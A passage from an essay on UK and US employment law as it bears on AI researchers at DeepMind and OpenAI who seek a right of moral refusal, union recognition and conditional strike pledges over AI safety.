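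DeepMind's organisers are asking for something similar, a right of moral refusal, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*. It is probably their best demand to strike over. They can't rely completely on Denning's suggestion, because a House of Lords judge warned in 1982 that a union could not create a trade dispute merely by insisting on a contract term. Teachers found a safer approach when they boycotted national school tests in 1993. The courts accepted that their dispute was mainly about workload, even though many teachers also disliked the tests.

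DeepMind's narrow view of what a recognised union could negotiate is correct when recognition is imposed by legal order, which covers only pay, hours and holidays. A voluntary agreement can cover much more. *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin, lists discipline and the allocation of duties among the possible subjects. Staff could also lawfully strike over some matters that the company has no duty to discuss. Most UK collective agreements are binding "in honour only", so if DeepMind agreed to restore its promise about weapons and then broke it, the union usually could not sue and would have to strike to enforce the agreement.

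The ballot rules make a quick strike difficult. Union members vote by post, and a majority of voters must support the strike. The Employment Rights Act 2025 relaxed several requirements from February 2026. Unions must now give employers 10 days' notice of a strike, down from 14, and a successful vote lasts for 12 months instead of six. The Act also removed a 12-week limit on strikers' protection against dismissal. It abolishes the rule that half of eligible members must vote, but only from a date that ministers choose. A union should aim for that turnout until it has confirmed that the rule has gone.

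A pledge that tells people to stop work the day after a breach cannot satisfy these rules unless the union has already balloted and given notice. Balloting a year ahead is risky because a court might decide that there is no dispute until a breach happens. DeepMind staff could instead ballot now over the right of refusal, which is a current demand, and use the result if the company later asked them to work on something they objected to.

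London staff at other companies could not lawfully strike to put pressure on OpenAI, because UK law has prohibited almost all sympathy strikes since 1990. In a conditional deal between staff in London and San Francisco, each group would therefore need a dispute with its own employer.

UK law may give more protection than US law to an individual who refuses dangerous work. An employer may not dismiss an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect herself "or other persons" from a danger she reasonably believes is serious and imminent. In 1999, an appeal tribunal held that "other persons" could include the public, in the case of a chef who refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat. A researcher ordered to release a model that failed its biological weapons tests might make the same argument, though she would struggle to show that the danger was imminent.

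### Do scarce researchers need the law?

Astral Codex Ten responds to most of these difficulties by arguing that top AI researchers don't need much legal protection because they are so hard to replace. On this view, they could strike over an industry-wide pause tomorrow and keep their jobs.

The reply is persuasive for a few famous people acting together. The law also protects workers less than it seems to. Suppose a company illegally fires a researcher who earns $600,000 a year, and she finds equally well-paid work two months later. The Board would normally subtract her new earnings from her back pay, leaving about $100,000, and it does not award punitive damages. That would do little to deter a company trying to launch a model worth billions.

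But instead of firing everyone, a company could dismiss three organisers and wait to see whether the other 197 signatories still wanted to strike. Some employers will even accept losing most of their staff. JS Tan, who co-wrote a book on technology workers' resistance, reminded Smith in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* that Elon Musk fired about 80% of Twitter's staff after taking it over. Twitter was not training a frontier model at the time, but many people had thought its engineers were indispensable too.

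Some workers are also much harder to replace than others at the same company. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer of 14 years, told Bansal that colleagues who lost their jobs no longer had several others to choose from. He was speaking of software engineers in general, who are in a weaker position than leading researchers. A pledge with a quota of 150 will need plenty of these engineers, and they are the most likely to ask a lawyer before signing.
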